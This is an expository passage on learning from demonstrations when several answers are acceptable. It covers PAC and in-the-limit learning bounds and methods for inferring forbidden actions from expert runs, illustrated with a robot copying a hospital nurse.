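It may seem odd to double the weight of rule B when the robot doesn't know whether passing left was a mistake. But the doubling is what limits the number of mistakes. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the weight it adds by doubling is never more than the weight it removes, and the total can't rise. The true rule never drops to zero, because every demonstration is correct under it, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total. Writing |R| for the number of rules, we get

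2^M ≤ |R|, and therefore M ≤ log₂|R|

With 1,024 rules, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, however many questions it answers. If it took a plain majority vote among the surviving rules, without the doubling, the guaranteed limit would be 1,023 mistakes, and it would make at least 511 on some collections of 1,024 rules.

To answer new questions after training on m examples, the learner picks a random point in its training for each question and gives the answer it would have given then. If the demonstrator is always right and the questions come independently from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ

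error ≤ (16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m

The number of demonstrations needed for an error of ε is therefore of order (log|R| + log(1/δ))/ε. For a million rules, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, this is a few thousand demonstrations, and a trillion rules would require less than twice as many. The number doesn't depend on how many correct answers each question has. If the demonstrator can be wrong, the learner can still come within ε of the demonstrator's success rate, but the number of demonstrations needed is then of order 1/ε².

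The obvious way to run this method is to store a weight for every rule, which is infeasible for a large neural network, where each setting of the parameters is a separate rule. Joshi and colleagues expect that practical versions will need shortcuts but leave open how well those would work.

The learner may never find out which rule is true. In the case with the strict and lenient rules, it always answers 0, which is correct under both, so it never makes a mistake. Both rules keep a weight of 1 forever, and the learner never discovers whether the answer 1 is acceptable. It may also be unable to copy the demonstrator's habits. If every answer to every question is correct, a learner can succeed without training, but no number of examples will show it which answer the demonstrator would give to a question it hasn't seen.

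### Full sets, yes-or-no answers and demonstrations

The guarantee requires a finite number of rules. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) dropped that restriction and assumed instead that no question has more than ℓ correct answers. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the learner must, with high probability, end up with a small error. They compared three kinds of feedback. In the hospital, a supervisor could list every acceptable action at a bed, a supervisor could say whether an action the robot proposes is acceptable, or the robot could just watch the nurse.

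One of the paper's examples uses three labels, 1, 2 and 3, which we can read as waiting, passing left and passing right. Suppose there are two kinds of hospital. In a relaxed hospital, waiting is acceptable at every bed, and so is passing on one side, so the acceptable set is {1, 2} at some beds and {1, 3} at others. In a busy hospital, waiting is never acceptable but passing on either side always is, so the set is {2, 3} at every bed.

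A robot that sees the full set of acceptable actions at a single bed can tell whether the hospital is relaxed or busy. It can then wait everywhere in a relaxed hospital, or pass left everywhere in a busy one, and never be wrong. Asking whether waiting is acceptable at one bed works just as well.

Suppose the robot watches only a nurse who never waits. In a relaxed hospital, the nurse passes each bed on its one acceptable side. In a busy hospital, where either side is acceptable, the nurse may happen to choose the same sides. The two records are then identical, and the absence formula doesn't help distinguish them because the nurse never waits in either hospital.

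The robot has no safe default action either. Suppose one hospital in three is busy, and in relaxed hospitals each side of a bed is equally likely to be the acceptable one. At a bed the robot hasn't seen, waiting is wrong if the hospital is busy, which has probability 1/3. Passing left is wrong if the hospital is relaxed and only the right side is acceptable, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the same is true of passing right. After any fixed number of demonstrations, nearly every bed in a hospital with enough beds is still new, so the robot is wrong about a third of the time.

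This is consistent with the hedging learner's guarantee. With 20 beds, there are 2^20 possible relaxed rules and one busy one, and the learner is guaranteed to make at most 20 mistakes. That is a weak guarantee, since the limit equals the number of beds. With unlimited beds, there are infinitely many rules, and the guarantee no longer limits the number of mistakes.

### Why the overlap between rules matters

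Hanneke and colleagues found that demonstrations are enough for a collection of rules if and only if full sets would be enough for all the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of those rules. Under the intersection of several rules, an answer is correct only if it is correct under all of them.

A demonstrator can give only answers that several rules all allow. Those answers are proper demonstrations under each rule, so a learner that sees only them must do well under all the rules at once, which requires finding their overlap. In the hospitals, the busy rule and a relaxed rule have only one action in common at each bed, which is to pass on the side the nurse does. To find the overlap, a learner would have to learn an arbitrary left or right for every bed, which is impossible without seeing the beds, even from full sets of correct answers.

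The number ℓ + 1 comes from the following argument. Suppose some sets, each with at most ℓ answers, have no answer in common. We can take one of the sets and, for each of its answers, pick another set that lacks it. Together with the first set, these make at most ℓ + 1 sets with no answer in common, so looking at larger groups of rules would reveal no new kind of conflict. In the hospitals, where ℓ is 2, looking only at pairs would not be enough, because any two of the sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} share an action but all three together do not.

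### How many demonstrations it can take

Even when demonstrations are enough, the learner may need a great many of them. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the complexity of the rules, the three kinds of feedback compare as follows when there are finitely many possible answers:

| Feedback | In the two-hospital example | Examples needed for an error of ε, when learning is possible |
|---|---|---|
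| Full set of correct answers | One bed is enough | About 1/ε |
| Yes or no to a proposed answer | One bed is enough | About 1/ε, times the number of possible answers |
| One demonstration | No fixed number is enough | Up to 1/ε^ℓ |

With three correct answers and an error target of 10%, that means on the order of 1,000 demonstrations, compared with 10 full sets. Halving the error target doubles the number of full sets but multiplies the number of demonstrations by eight. These figures only illustrate the growth, because Hanneke and colleagues state their lower bound for errors of at most 1/256 and for the worst collections of rules. Some equally complex collections need only about 1/ε demonstrations.

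Their worst case also has a hospital version, with ten floors, ten corridors on each floor and ten beds in each corridor. Passing left is unacceptable on one floor, passing right is unacceptable in the corridor with one particular number on every floor, and waiting is unacceptable at one bed position in every corridor. For each bed, a coin toss has settled whether the nurse passes left or right, and that choice is always acceptable there, even if one of these rules would otherwise forbid it.

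The robot can't learn the three restrictions from the nurse's choices. At a bed it hasn't seen, passing left is wrong if the bed is on the restricted floor and the nurse would have passed right, which has a probability of 1/20. Passing right is equally likely to be wrong, and waiting is twice as likely. So the robot is wrong at least 5% of the time at new beds, and it can get its overall error well below that only by watching the nurse at a large share of the 1,000 beds. It would learn the restrictions much sooner from lists of acceptable actions. About one list in twenty would omit passing left, which would show the robot which floor is restricted, and it could usually learn all three restrictions from a few dozen lists.

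### When nothing fits perfectly

So far, one of the candidate rules has been exactly right. Demonstrations are even less informative when none of them is. Suppose the same situation keeps arising, and the nurse passes left, passes right and waits a third of the time each. Passing left and passing right might both be acceptable on two thirds of these occasions, with only waiting acceptable on the rest. Or the two actions acceptable on the same occasions might be passing left and waiting, or passing right and waiting, with only the third action acceptable on the rest. The nurse's record could be the same in all three cases.

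A robot that knew the pair would choose an action from it and be wrong a third of the time. If it doesn't know the pair and all three possible pairs are equally likely, any action it chooses is wrong 4/9 of the time on average. Hanneke and colleagues use this kind of case to show that every learner's error rate can exceed the best rule's by at least 1/9, however many demonstrations it has. If a supervisor listed the acceptable actions each time, the robot would soon learn the pair.

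Imperfect demonstrators cause less trouble if the learner may give several answers and only the best one counts, as is common in tests of AI systems that write programs or proofs. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) studied this arrangement in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*. They return to the finite collection of rules but assume nothing about how good the demonstrator is. The learner aims to come within ε of the demonstrator's success rate.

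In the simplest case there are two possible answers, a and b, and only one is right. The demonstrator gives the right one with probability 1/2 + 2ε. Suppose ε is 5%, so that the demonstrator is right 60% of the time and the learner must be right at least 55% of the time. Random guessing is right only half the time, so a learner allowed one answer has to work out which answer the demonstrator slightly favours. That takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, or 400 if we ignore constants. A learner allowed two answers can give both and is always right.

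Chakraborty and Ma proved that the improvement is general. With N rules and k answers, where k is at least 2, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case is of order

(1/ε) · (log N / log k + log(1/δ))

Most of the gain comes from the second answer, which replaces 1/ε² with 1/ε. Further answers reduce the part that depends on the number of rules, log N / log k. For a million rules, this is about 20 with two answers and 6 with ten. The gain from further answers can vanish if the same policy has to match the demonstrator under every rule, not just the true one, but the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains.

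These results assume no penalty for wrong answers, provided a right one comes with them. That is reasonable when someone can easily check the answers, as with a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. But a robot at a bed gets only one attempt. Giving both a and b also doesn't help the learner find out which of them is wrong, so it would be no better at flagging wrong answers.

### Continuing a list without knowing the rule

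An older theory allows infinitely many rules and puts no limit on the number of correct answers, but gives the learner unlimited time. In 1967, Mark Gold asked whether a learner could identify a language from examples alone. A language here is a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. The learner knows a list of candidate languages, sees strings from the true one in any order, and guesses after each string which candidate it is. It succeeds if every guess is right from some point on. Gold proved that this is impossible in general, even for quite simple families of languages. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists allow it, and very few do.

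Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* uses numbers instead of strings to prove that a learner may never settle on the right answer, even if every correct example eventually appears. The candidate answers are all the evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers that either start somewhere and run upwards forever or run forever in both directions. An adversary chooses the examples to mislead the learner, beginning with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must at some point guess "0 and upwards", or it would fail if that were the truth. As soon as it does, the adversary gives −1 and then continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and upwards", then gives −2, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the true sequence is all of them, but the learner keeps returning to wrong guesses.

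Producing new members of the sequence is easier. If the learner has seen 4 and 7, every candidate that contains both also contains 10, 13 and 16. The learner can safely name those numbers without knowing where the sequence starts or whether it has a first member.

With other lists, the candidates that fit the examples may have no unseen item in common, so the learner needs a different method. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that a learner that produces items from the first candidate on the list that fits can get stuck on one that is too large, because examples from a smaller set within it will never contradict it. Suppose the list begins with all positive whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, in that order, and the correct set is the even numbers. This learner would stay with the first candidate forever and might well produce 7, which is not even.

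Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner keeps a candidate only if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the kept candidates as a chain, each lying inside those before it. After t examples, the learner considers the first t candidates and produces a new item from the last one it has kept. Suppose the correct answers are the even numbers, the examples so far are 4, 8 and 12, and the last candidate kept is the multiples of 4. The learner offers 16, which is valid because it is even, although the candidate is too narrow. If 6 appears later, the learner drops the multiples of 4.

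The method works because some example will eventually rule out any earlier candidate that doesn't contain the whole true set. Once all such candidates are ruled out, the true set joins the chain permanently and contains every set after it in the chain, though the learner never knows when this has happened.

If the list of candidates is finite, a fixed number of different examples is enough for the learner to produce new correct answers, and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that this number depends only on the list, not on which candidate is true. No fixed number is always enough to identify the true candidate. If the candidates are "all strings" and "strings of even length", the learner can safely produce even-length strings from the start, but no number of even-length examples proves that odd-length strings are wrong.

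### Acting acceptably and recognising what is unacceptable

A learner can therefore often act acceptably while ignorant of much of the acceptable set, by keeping to actions it can be fairly sure of. That caution is harmless when the learner chooses its own actions, but it makes the learner a poor monitor of anyone else's. After 4, 8 and 12, a monitor that relied on the learner's current candidate would flag 6, a false alarm, while one that relied on the first candidate to fit would pass 7, a missed alarm.

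A better monitor would not help in general. Karbasi and colleagues proved that a monitor given only correct examples can succeed only where identification is possible. Suppose that, for some list of candidates, a monitor could always settle eventually on whether a given machine ever produces an invalid item. We could then treat each candidate in turn as the machine's output. The monitor would eventually reject every candidate that includes an invalid item, and the examples would eventually rule out every candidate that omits a valid one. Only the true set would remain, so we would have solved Gold's problem.

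Labelled invalid items remove this obstacle, because the monitor then only has to check whether the machine produces any item labelled "wrong". If the machine ever goes wrong, such an item will eventually turn up. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a reliable monitor would need, and whether the result would still hold if some labels were mistaken.

Each of these guarantees has its own conditions:

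| Result | What the learner can do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Answer nearly all new questions correctly | A finite list of rules that includes the true one, demonstrations that are always correct, and new questions from the same source as the old ones |
| Hanneke and colleagues | The same, with infinitely many rules | A limit on the number of correct answers, a true rule in the collection, and intersections that full sets would make learnable |
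| Chakraborty and Ma | Nearly match an imperfect demonstrator | A finite list of rules, at least two answers per question, and a score that counts only the best |
| *Language Generation in the Limit* | Eventually produce only valid new items | A list of infinite candidate sets that includes the true one, a way to check whether any item belongs to any candidate, and examples that eventually cover every valid item |
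| Karbasi and colleagues, with labels | Eventually settle whether a machine ever errs | Correct labels that eventually cover every possible item, valid or not |

The nurse's ten runs meet few of these conditions. For example, the robot's list of rules may well leave out the true one, as it would if it had no rule about what may pass above a patient. A supervisor can label lifting a tray over a patient as wrong without anyone having to try it, which makes labels easier to get. But no supervisor will label every possible action, and the unlabeled ones may include some that no nurse would ever take.

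## Can forbidden actions be found by looking at what the demonstrator passed up?

An observer who knows the nurse's goal may be able to infer that lifting the tray over the patient is wrong, even if nobody has labelled it so. Suppose the nurse wants to deliver the tray as fast as possible. Passing the bed takes a minute, and lifting the tray over the patient would take half a minute. If the nurse never lifts it over the patient, something probably forbids doing so. Waiting takes three minutes, so the nurse would avoid it even if it were acceptable. Never seeing the nurse wait is therefore no evidence that waiting is wrong.

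Constraint inference uses this reasoning to infer forbidden states or actions from rewarding options that the demonstrator passed up. It can distinguish lifting the tray from waiting, which counting the nurse's actions cannot do. But it can't identify a forbidden action that offers the demonstrator no advantage. Pushing the bed takes a minute, the same as passing it, so a nurse in a hurry has no reason to prefer pushing, and never seeing the nurse push it is no evidence that pushing is forbidden. The method usually assumes the reward is known, whereas inverse reinforcement learning has to infer it.

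### Searching for better runs

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, search systematically for options the demonstrator passed up. They assume the observer knows what quantity the demonstrator is minimising, such as time or distance, as well as how the vehicle moves and where each run starts and ends. If the demonstrated run minimises that quantity among permitted runs, any run that achieves a lower value while respecting the known limits must break an unknown limit.

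The algorithm looks for runs that score better than the demonstrated one. It starts from the demonstrated run, picks a random direction in which to alter it, and works out how far it can go while the run still scores better and stays physically possible. It then jumps to a random point in that range and repeats the process from there.

A cheaper run shows only that something along it is forbidden. To find out what, the algorithm divides the space into cells and sets O(z) to 1 if cell z is forbidden and 0 if it isn't. It then looks for maps that satisfy two conditions:

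Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of every demonstrated run

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of every cheaper run

Small alterations are the most informative. If a cheaper run differs from a demonstrated one in a single cell, that cell must be forbidden.

Chou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-by-five grid containing a U-shaped obstacle. Before any demonstrations, there are 2^25 possible maps, or about 34 million. The table gives the number that remain:

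| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps that fit the demonstrations alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Maps that also explain why nobody took a shorter path | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three maps differ in which of two squares they mark as forbidden. At least one must be forbidden, but no further demonstration could show which, because no shorter path crosses just one of them.

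To test a cell, this method assumes that the cell is safe and checks whether any map still fits. If none does, the cell must be forbidden. If some of the maps that fit forbid the cell and others allow it, the method leaves the cell undecided, which is the right result for waiting.

The method leaves many cells undecided. Chou and colleagues proved that it can show a cell is forbidden only if the cell is within one time step's movement of the forbidden region's edge. A run that goes deeper must first cross cells nearer the edge, and those cells alone could be why the demonstrator avoided it. If the demonstrator is minimizing distance, a straight-line demonstration provides no evidence, because there is no shorter path to pass up.

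The method can also mark safe cells as forbidden, as it did with some cells in a simulation of a car-like vehicle. The sampled runs through those cells were faster only because they also cut through the real obstacle, and no demonstration had crossed the cells to show that they were safe.

The nurse's two detours are a further problem. Under the strict version of the argument, these slower runs would imply that passing the bed is forbidden, but the nurse passed it in the other eight runs. Chou and colleagues allow for this with a stated margin for how slow the demonstrator can be. If the nurse never takes more than three times as long as necessary, a three-minute detour shows only that no acceptable option takes less than a minute. The detour still rules out lifting the tray, but the one-minute runs no longer do, because they now rule out only options that take less than 20 seconds.

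### How much does a prohibition explain?

When several maps fit, the observer needs a way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank prohibitions by how much each one improves the prediction of what the demonstrator did. They apply the Boltzmann formula to whole runs, so that a permitted run ξ with total reward R(ξ) has probability

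P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted runs, and the scale of R includes β. This version is exact only when actions have certain outcomes.

A new prohibition removes some runs from the sum. If those runs had a total probability of p, Z shrinks to (1 − p)Z, and every run that remains becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. For N independent demonstrations, none of which breaks the prohibition, the likelihood is therefore multiplied by

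(1 / (1 − p))^N

If even one demonstration breaks a proposed prohibition, the likelihood falls to zero, so the best prohibition is the one that removes the most probability while allowing every demonstration. If all the options are equally likely, this is the size principle again. With four equally likely actions, banning one that the nurse never took in ten runs makes those runs 17.8 times as likely, the same factor as before.

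The factor is never less than 1, so forbidding something the demonstrator didn't do can't make the explanation worse. Scobee and Sastry point out that an observer who may choose any set of prohibitions always does best by forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated.

They avoid this by adding one prohibition at a time. Each candidate bans one state, one action, or one feature, such as being on a certain kind of ground. The algorithm adds the candidate that removes the most remaining probability, recalculates, and repeats. This greedy procedure may miss the best combination, but they proved that it always removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

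The algorithm stops when the next prohibition would improve the fit too little. It measures the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrated runs and the predicted ones. Adding a prohibition reduces this by

ln(1 / (1 − p))

Scobee and Sastry mainly use a threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm bans an unused option only if the model predicts that more than about 9.5% of runs would use it.

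### Four routes through the hospital

Suppose four routes lead from the kitchen to a ward. An observer knows how long each route takes and how much the nurse cares about time, and calculates how often the nurse would use each one if all were allowed. The nurse then makes ten deliveries.

| Route | Expected share | Times used | Expected share once A is banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | – |
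| B | 29% | 7 | 72.5% |
| C | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| D | 1% | 0 | 2.5% |

Banning route A multiplies the likelihood of the ten deliveries by (1/0.4)^10, or about 9,500. If A were allowed, we would expect the nurse to have used it about six times, but the nurse never did. The algorithm can't ban B or C because the nurse used them. Also banning D multiplies the likelihood by a further (1/0.975)^10, or about 1.3.

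There is hardly any evidence that D is forbidden. If D is allowed, about 78% of ten-delivery records would not include it, so a record without D is only about 1.3 times as likely if D is forbidden. An observer who initially gave a 20% chance that D is forbidden should now put it at 24%. But maximum likelihood does not use that initial estimate, and it would ban D because any ratio above 1 improves the fit. Only the stopping rule can prevent this. Banning A improves the fit by 0.92 and banning D by 0.025, so a threshold of 0.1 leaves D allowed, while a threshold of 0.02 bans it.

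The stopping rule does not depend on how many deliveries the observer has seen. After a thousand deliveries without D, banning it would multiply the likelihood by about 100 billion, which is overwhelming evidence if the model is right. But the improvement in fit per delivery would still be 0.025, so the algorithm would still not ban D. The threshold that keeps it from banning harmless options that are rarely chosen also keeps it from identifying forbidden ones.

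The algorithm can wrongly ban a common option when the record is short. Once A is banned, the nurse should use C a quarter of the time, so if the observer has seen only three deliveries, there is a 42% chance that C is missing from all of them. In that case the algorithm will ban C, because its expected share of 25% is far above the threshold. With ten deliveries, the chance of this mistake falls to about 6%.

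### A simulated grid and sixteen walkers

Scobee and Sastry's simulation followed the same pattern. Agents crossed a nine-by-nine grid by short paths while avoiding certain squares, certain moves and one kind of ground. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly inferred restrictions of all three types, but it never inferred the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the agents wouldn't have made that move even if it had been allowed.

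They defined the false-positive rate as the share of inferred prohibitions that aren't real, which is one minus the precision. In their graphs, which average ten sets of demonstrations per point, the rate falls with more demonstrations and rises with a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the model's prohibitions were false even though it matched the data closely, so a close fit is weak evidence that the prohibitions are right.

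In another test of the method, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm divided the floor into one-foot squares and correctly inferred that something was in the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, but the ones it banned made the missed ones unlikely to be visited. It also banned three empty squares. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle but might also have banned more of the open floor.

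### Why one task teaches too many prohibitions

A demonstrator with one goal has no reason to visit most places. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) explains that this leads a learner to forbid too much, because it treats places the demonstrator never visited as forbidden. Adding other tasks helps because they give the demonstrator reasons to visit more of the places that are allowed.

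The method is a game between two algorithms. One searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The other then picks the constraint that best separates that behaviour from the expert's. In the corridor, the first algorithm would initially lift the tray over the patient. The nurse never does that, so the second algorithm would forbid it, and the first would have to find another way.

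Learning algorithms usually include some deliberate randomness, so the first algorithm will occasionally wait behind the bed. Because waiting also distinguishes the first algorithm from the nurse, the second algorithm has an incentive to forbid waiting too, and eventually everything else the nurse didn't do.

Kim and colleagues propose using demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but share a constraint. A nurse moving a sleeping patient might prefer to wait rather than squeeze past the bed. Once the nurse waits during one task, a constraint shared by every task can't forbid waiting. Unlike the repeated method of Amin and colleagues, their method doesn't require the robot to choose the tasks or ask the expert anything.

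Identifying the constraint exactly can take a great many tasks. In the general case, a constraint assigns a penalty to every action in every situation, so a grid of 100 squares with four moves in each has 400 unknown penalties. Kim and colleagues proved that 400 experts would be enough to determine them, up to a common scale. But every expert must be optimal, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. Each must also be at the limit of what the constraint allows, so that the constraint reduces the reward that expert earns. Kim and colleagues admit that these are strong conditions.

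A learner needs less if future tasks come from the same source as the demonstrated ones, because it only has to know the constraint in the situations those tasks lead to. The number of demonstrated tasks it needs to be nearly as safe as the experts, on average, grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. This guarantee covers the average task, so a rare task could still lead the learner into a situation it has misjudged.

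In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze to one of ten goals along the right-hand side. On a ten-by-ten map of the maze, 36 squares were wall and 64 were free. Counting squares on the published maps gives the following results:

| How the method used the demonstrations | Free squares wrongly forbidden |
|---|---|
| One task | 15 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, then averaged | 16 |
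| Ten tasks learned separately, then combined by taking the highest score for each square | 33 |
| Ten tasks learned together | 0 |

The constraint learned from one task included every wall, but its precision was only 71%, and it forbade seven of the ten goals. Learning from the tasks separately didn't help, because each of the ten constraints included false walls. When the method learned from all ten tasks together, it mapped the walls exactly. But this was a single maze with carefully varied goals, and the experts were algorithms with access to the wall locations.

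Narrowing the candidate constraints can be enough when there is only one task. In two other experiments, Kim and colleagues had the learner consider only limits on the robot's speed or straight boundaries on its position. The learner then found nearly the right limit from one task. It couldn't forbid scattered places that the expert had ignored, because no candidate constraint had that shape.

### The case for forbidding everything unseen

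As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and allows the learner only mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours. Kim and colleagues try to avoid the conclusion that all unseen behaviour is unsafe, but accepting it means the observer doesn't need to know what the demonstrators wanted.

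A good argument supports this caution. Suppose the constraint is an unknown limit on the average number of near misses per delivery. The nurse's favourite route and the detour both stay within it. A robot that chooses between them by coin toss will have an average somewhere between theirs, so it must stay within the limit too. The robot follows one complete demonstration on each delivery, whereas averaging two paths around a bed could lead it straight into the bed.

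Behaviour outside the mixtures has no such guarantee, because we can always write a constraint that all the demonstrations satisfy and the new behaviour breaks. For waiting, this could be a limit on standing still in corridors. An observer who doesn't know the nurse's goals can't tell whether the hospital has such a limit, and so can't guarantee that waiting is safe.

However, a lack of proof that waiting is safe is different from evidence that it is unsafe. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to replaying what experts did may perform extremely badly on a new task. The robot loses little from this limit if the demonstrations already include a good way to do everything it will be asked to do. But if both sides of the corridor and the other route are blocked, a robot limited to the nurse's ten runs has no permitted action, even though it could wait.

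### Different people, same blind spots

Several demonstrators with different tastes should try more of the permitted actions than one would. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* (MOCI), a method from May 2026, tries to use this. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) start with unlabelled runs by different kinds of people. The algorithm alternates between guessing which kind of person produced each run and estimating what each kind prefers. It then adds prohibitions that apply to everyone, choosing them greedily as Scobee and Sastry do.

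In the main demonstration, simulated experts crossed a six-by-six grid. One kind liked grass, the other liked rocks, and water was forbidden to both. From ten runs of each kind, MOCI correctly learned both preferences and identified the water as forbidden. It also marked as forbidden several harmless tiles that neither kind of expert had visited. The grass-lovers' detours covered some tiles that the rock-lovers ignored, but there were still tiles that neither had any reason to visit.

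Over 50 sets of simulated demonstrations, MOCI found 95.5% of the forbidden tiles with a precision of 87%, so about 13% of its bans were false alarms. Shah and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 2.1%, which appears to be the share of harmless tiles that the algorithm banned. Scobee and Sastry's paper uses the same term for the share of bans that were wrong. The two figures are consistent because most tiles are harmless, so banning 2% of them was enough to account for about 13% of the bans.

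The threshold in these runs was 0.05, so by the formula above, the algorithm can ban an unvisited tile if it expects roughly 5% of runs to cross it. But a harmless tile that 5% of runs cross has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of 20 runs, so we should expect some false alarms.

Shah and colleagues found that MOCI had a mean squared error of 0.027 on a five-by-five grid, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. Recognising two kinds of expert probably did not produce this improvement. In the 50-run test, a version of MOCI that assumed only one kind had an error of 0.027 and the full version had an error of 0.023, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

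### Inventing the runs that the expert passed up

CF-KKT, a method from October 2026, searches for better runs as Chou and colleagues' method did, but it doesn't require a known model of how the robot moves. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, first train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the result of each movement. The algorithm then randomly changes the actions in a stretch of 24 demonstrated steps to create 64 variations. It keeps each variation that the network predicts would have earned more reward than the expert's actions, including the estimated reward from later steps.

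If the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, each of these counterfactual runs must break a constraint. The algorithm uses them as examples of forbidden behaviour, so no one has to collect unsafe runs on a real robot.

The method's other half uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test of whether a solution is the best one the constraints allow. Roughly, if a small change to the expert's behaviour would increase the reward, a constraint must be blocking that change. This helps the algorithm place the constraint's boundary close to where the expert stopped.

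Zhang and colleagues checked the invented runs against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the runs contained at least one forbidden state, so the central idea of constraint inference worked well there. But the algorithm trains on the average score of a whole run, and in the worst task only 75% of the states in the selected runs were forbidden. The rest were harmless states that appeared in the same runs as forbidden ones.

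The table below compares CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from a fixed dataset but needs examples of possibly unsafe behaviour to infer the constraint. It also shows how much of a separate set of imperfect behaviour the true constraint and CF-KKT would each allow.

| Simulated robot and its constraint | Violations per 1,000 steps, ICSDICE | Violations per 1,000 steps, CF-KKT | Movements truly allowed | Movements CF-KKT allows |
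|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
| Four-legged, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| One-legged, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| Two-legged runner, barrier behind it | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
| Two-legged walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

In every task, CF-KKT had fewer violations but was too strict. For the one-legged robot, it allowed 24% of movements when 45% were harmless, so it must have rejected at least 47% of the harmless ones. The same calculation gives at least 12% for the four-legged robot with a speed limit. These are minimums because some of the movements it allowed may have been forbidden.

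Without the KKT part, the constraint rejected every movement in the test set in all five tasks. It still ranked forbidden states above harmless ones quite well, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. In three of the tasks the robot had very few violations, mostly because it hardly did anything. Zhang and colleagues also tried the KKT part alone, which was too permissive in four of the five tasks.

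### Letting the robot return to safety

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that adjusts action values rather than producing a list of prohibitions. SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate whether each situation looks like one from the demonstrations. In familiar situations, the robot receives the ordinary task reward. In unfamiliar ones, it receives a penalty, and the method lowers the value of any action that looks better than what the expert did in a similar situation. The robot can still enter unfamiliar situations and can learn how to get back.

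Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 keyboard demonstrations for each of four simulated driving tasks. They compared SafeQIL with several methods, including a standard learner that ignored safety and VICRL, which infers a range of possible constraints. Each pair of numbers gives the reward, then the safety cost (lower is better).

| Task | Ignores safety | VICRL | SafeQIL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
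| Reach a goal among hazards | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within a boundary | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press the right button | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

VICRL did best on the circling task, where the only constraint was a boundary. On the two most complicated tasks, it kept safety cost low but its reward collapsed, which Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute to constraining the robot too much. SafeQIL lost less reward on those tasks, but its own reward was negative on both. The human demonstrators incurred no safety cost on any task and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four. Their results show that each task could be done safely and well, but none of these methods reliably learned to do so from 40 examples.

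### What if the observer is wrong about the nurse's goal?

Most of these methods have so far assumed that the observer knows what the demonstrator wanted. Suppose route A goes past the staff canteen, and the nurse avoids it because colleagues there always want to chat. Route A is allowed, but the nurse would use it on only 2% of deliveries, so there is an 82% chance that the nurse won't use it in ten deliveries. An observer who thinks the nurse cares only about time still expects six uses in ten, and concludes that ten deliveries without route A are 9,500 times more likely if it is forbidden. A single delivery by route A would refute this, but until then every delivery makes the observer more certain of the mistake.

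People often pass up an action for reasons other than its being forbidden. Most of the car trips that Zhu and Levinson tracked did not follow the fastest route, and an observer who assumed that the drivers only wanted to save time could easily mistake many open streets for closed ones.

The method in Yang and Sibai's *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) compares the expert with a reference controller, a rule for how the expert would act if safety didn't matter. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if the expert departs from that rule where nothing is forbidden, the method treats the places the expert skipped as forbidden.

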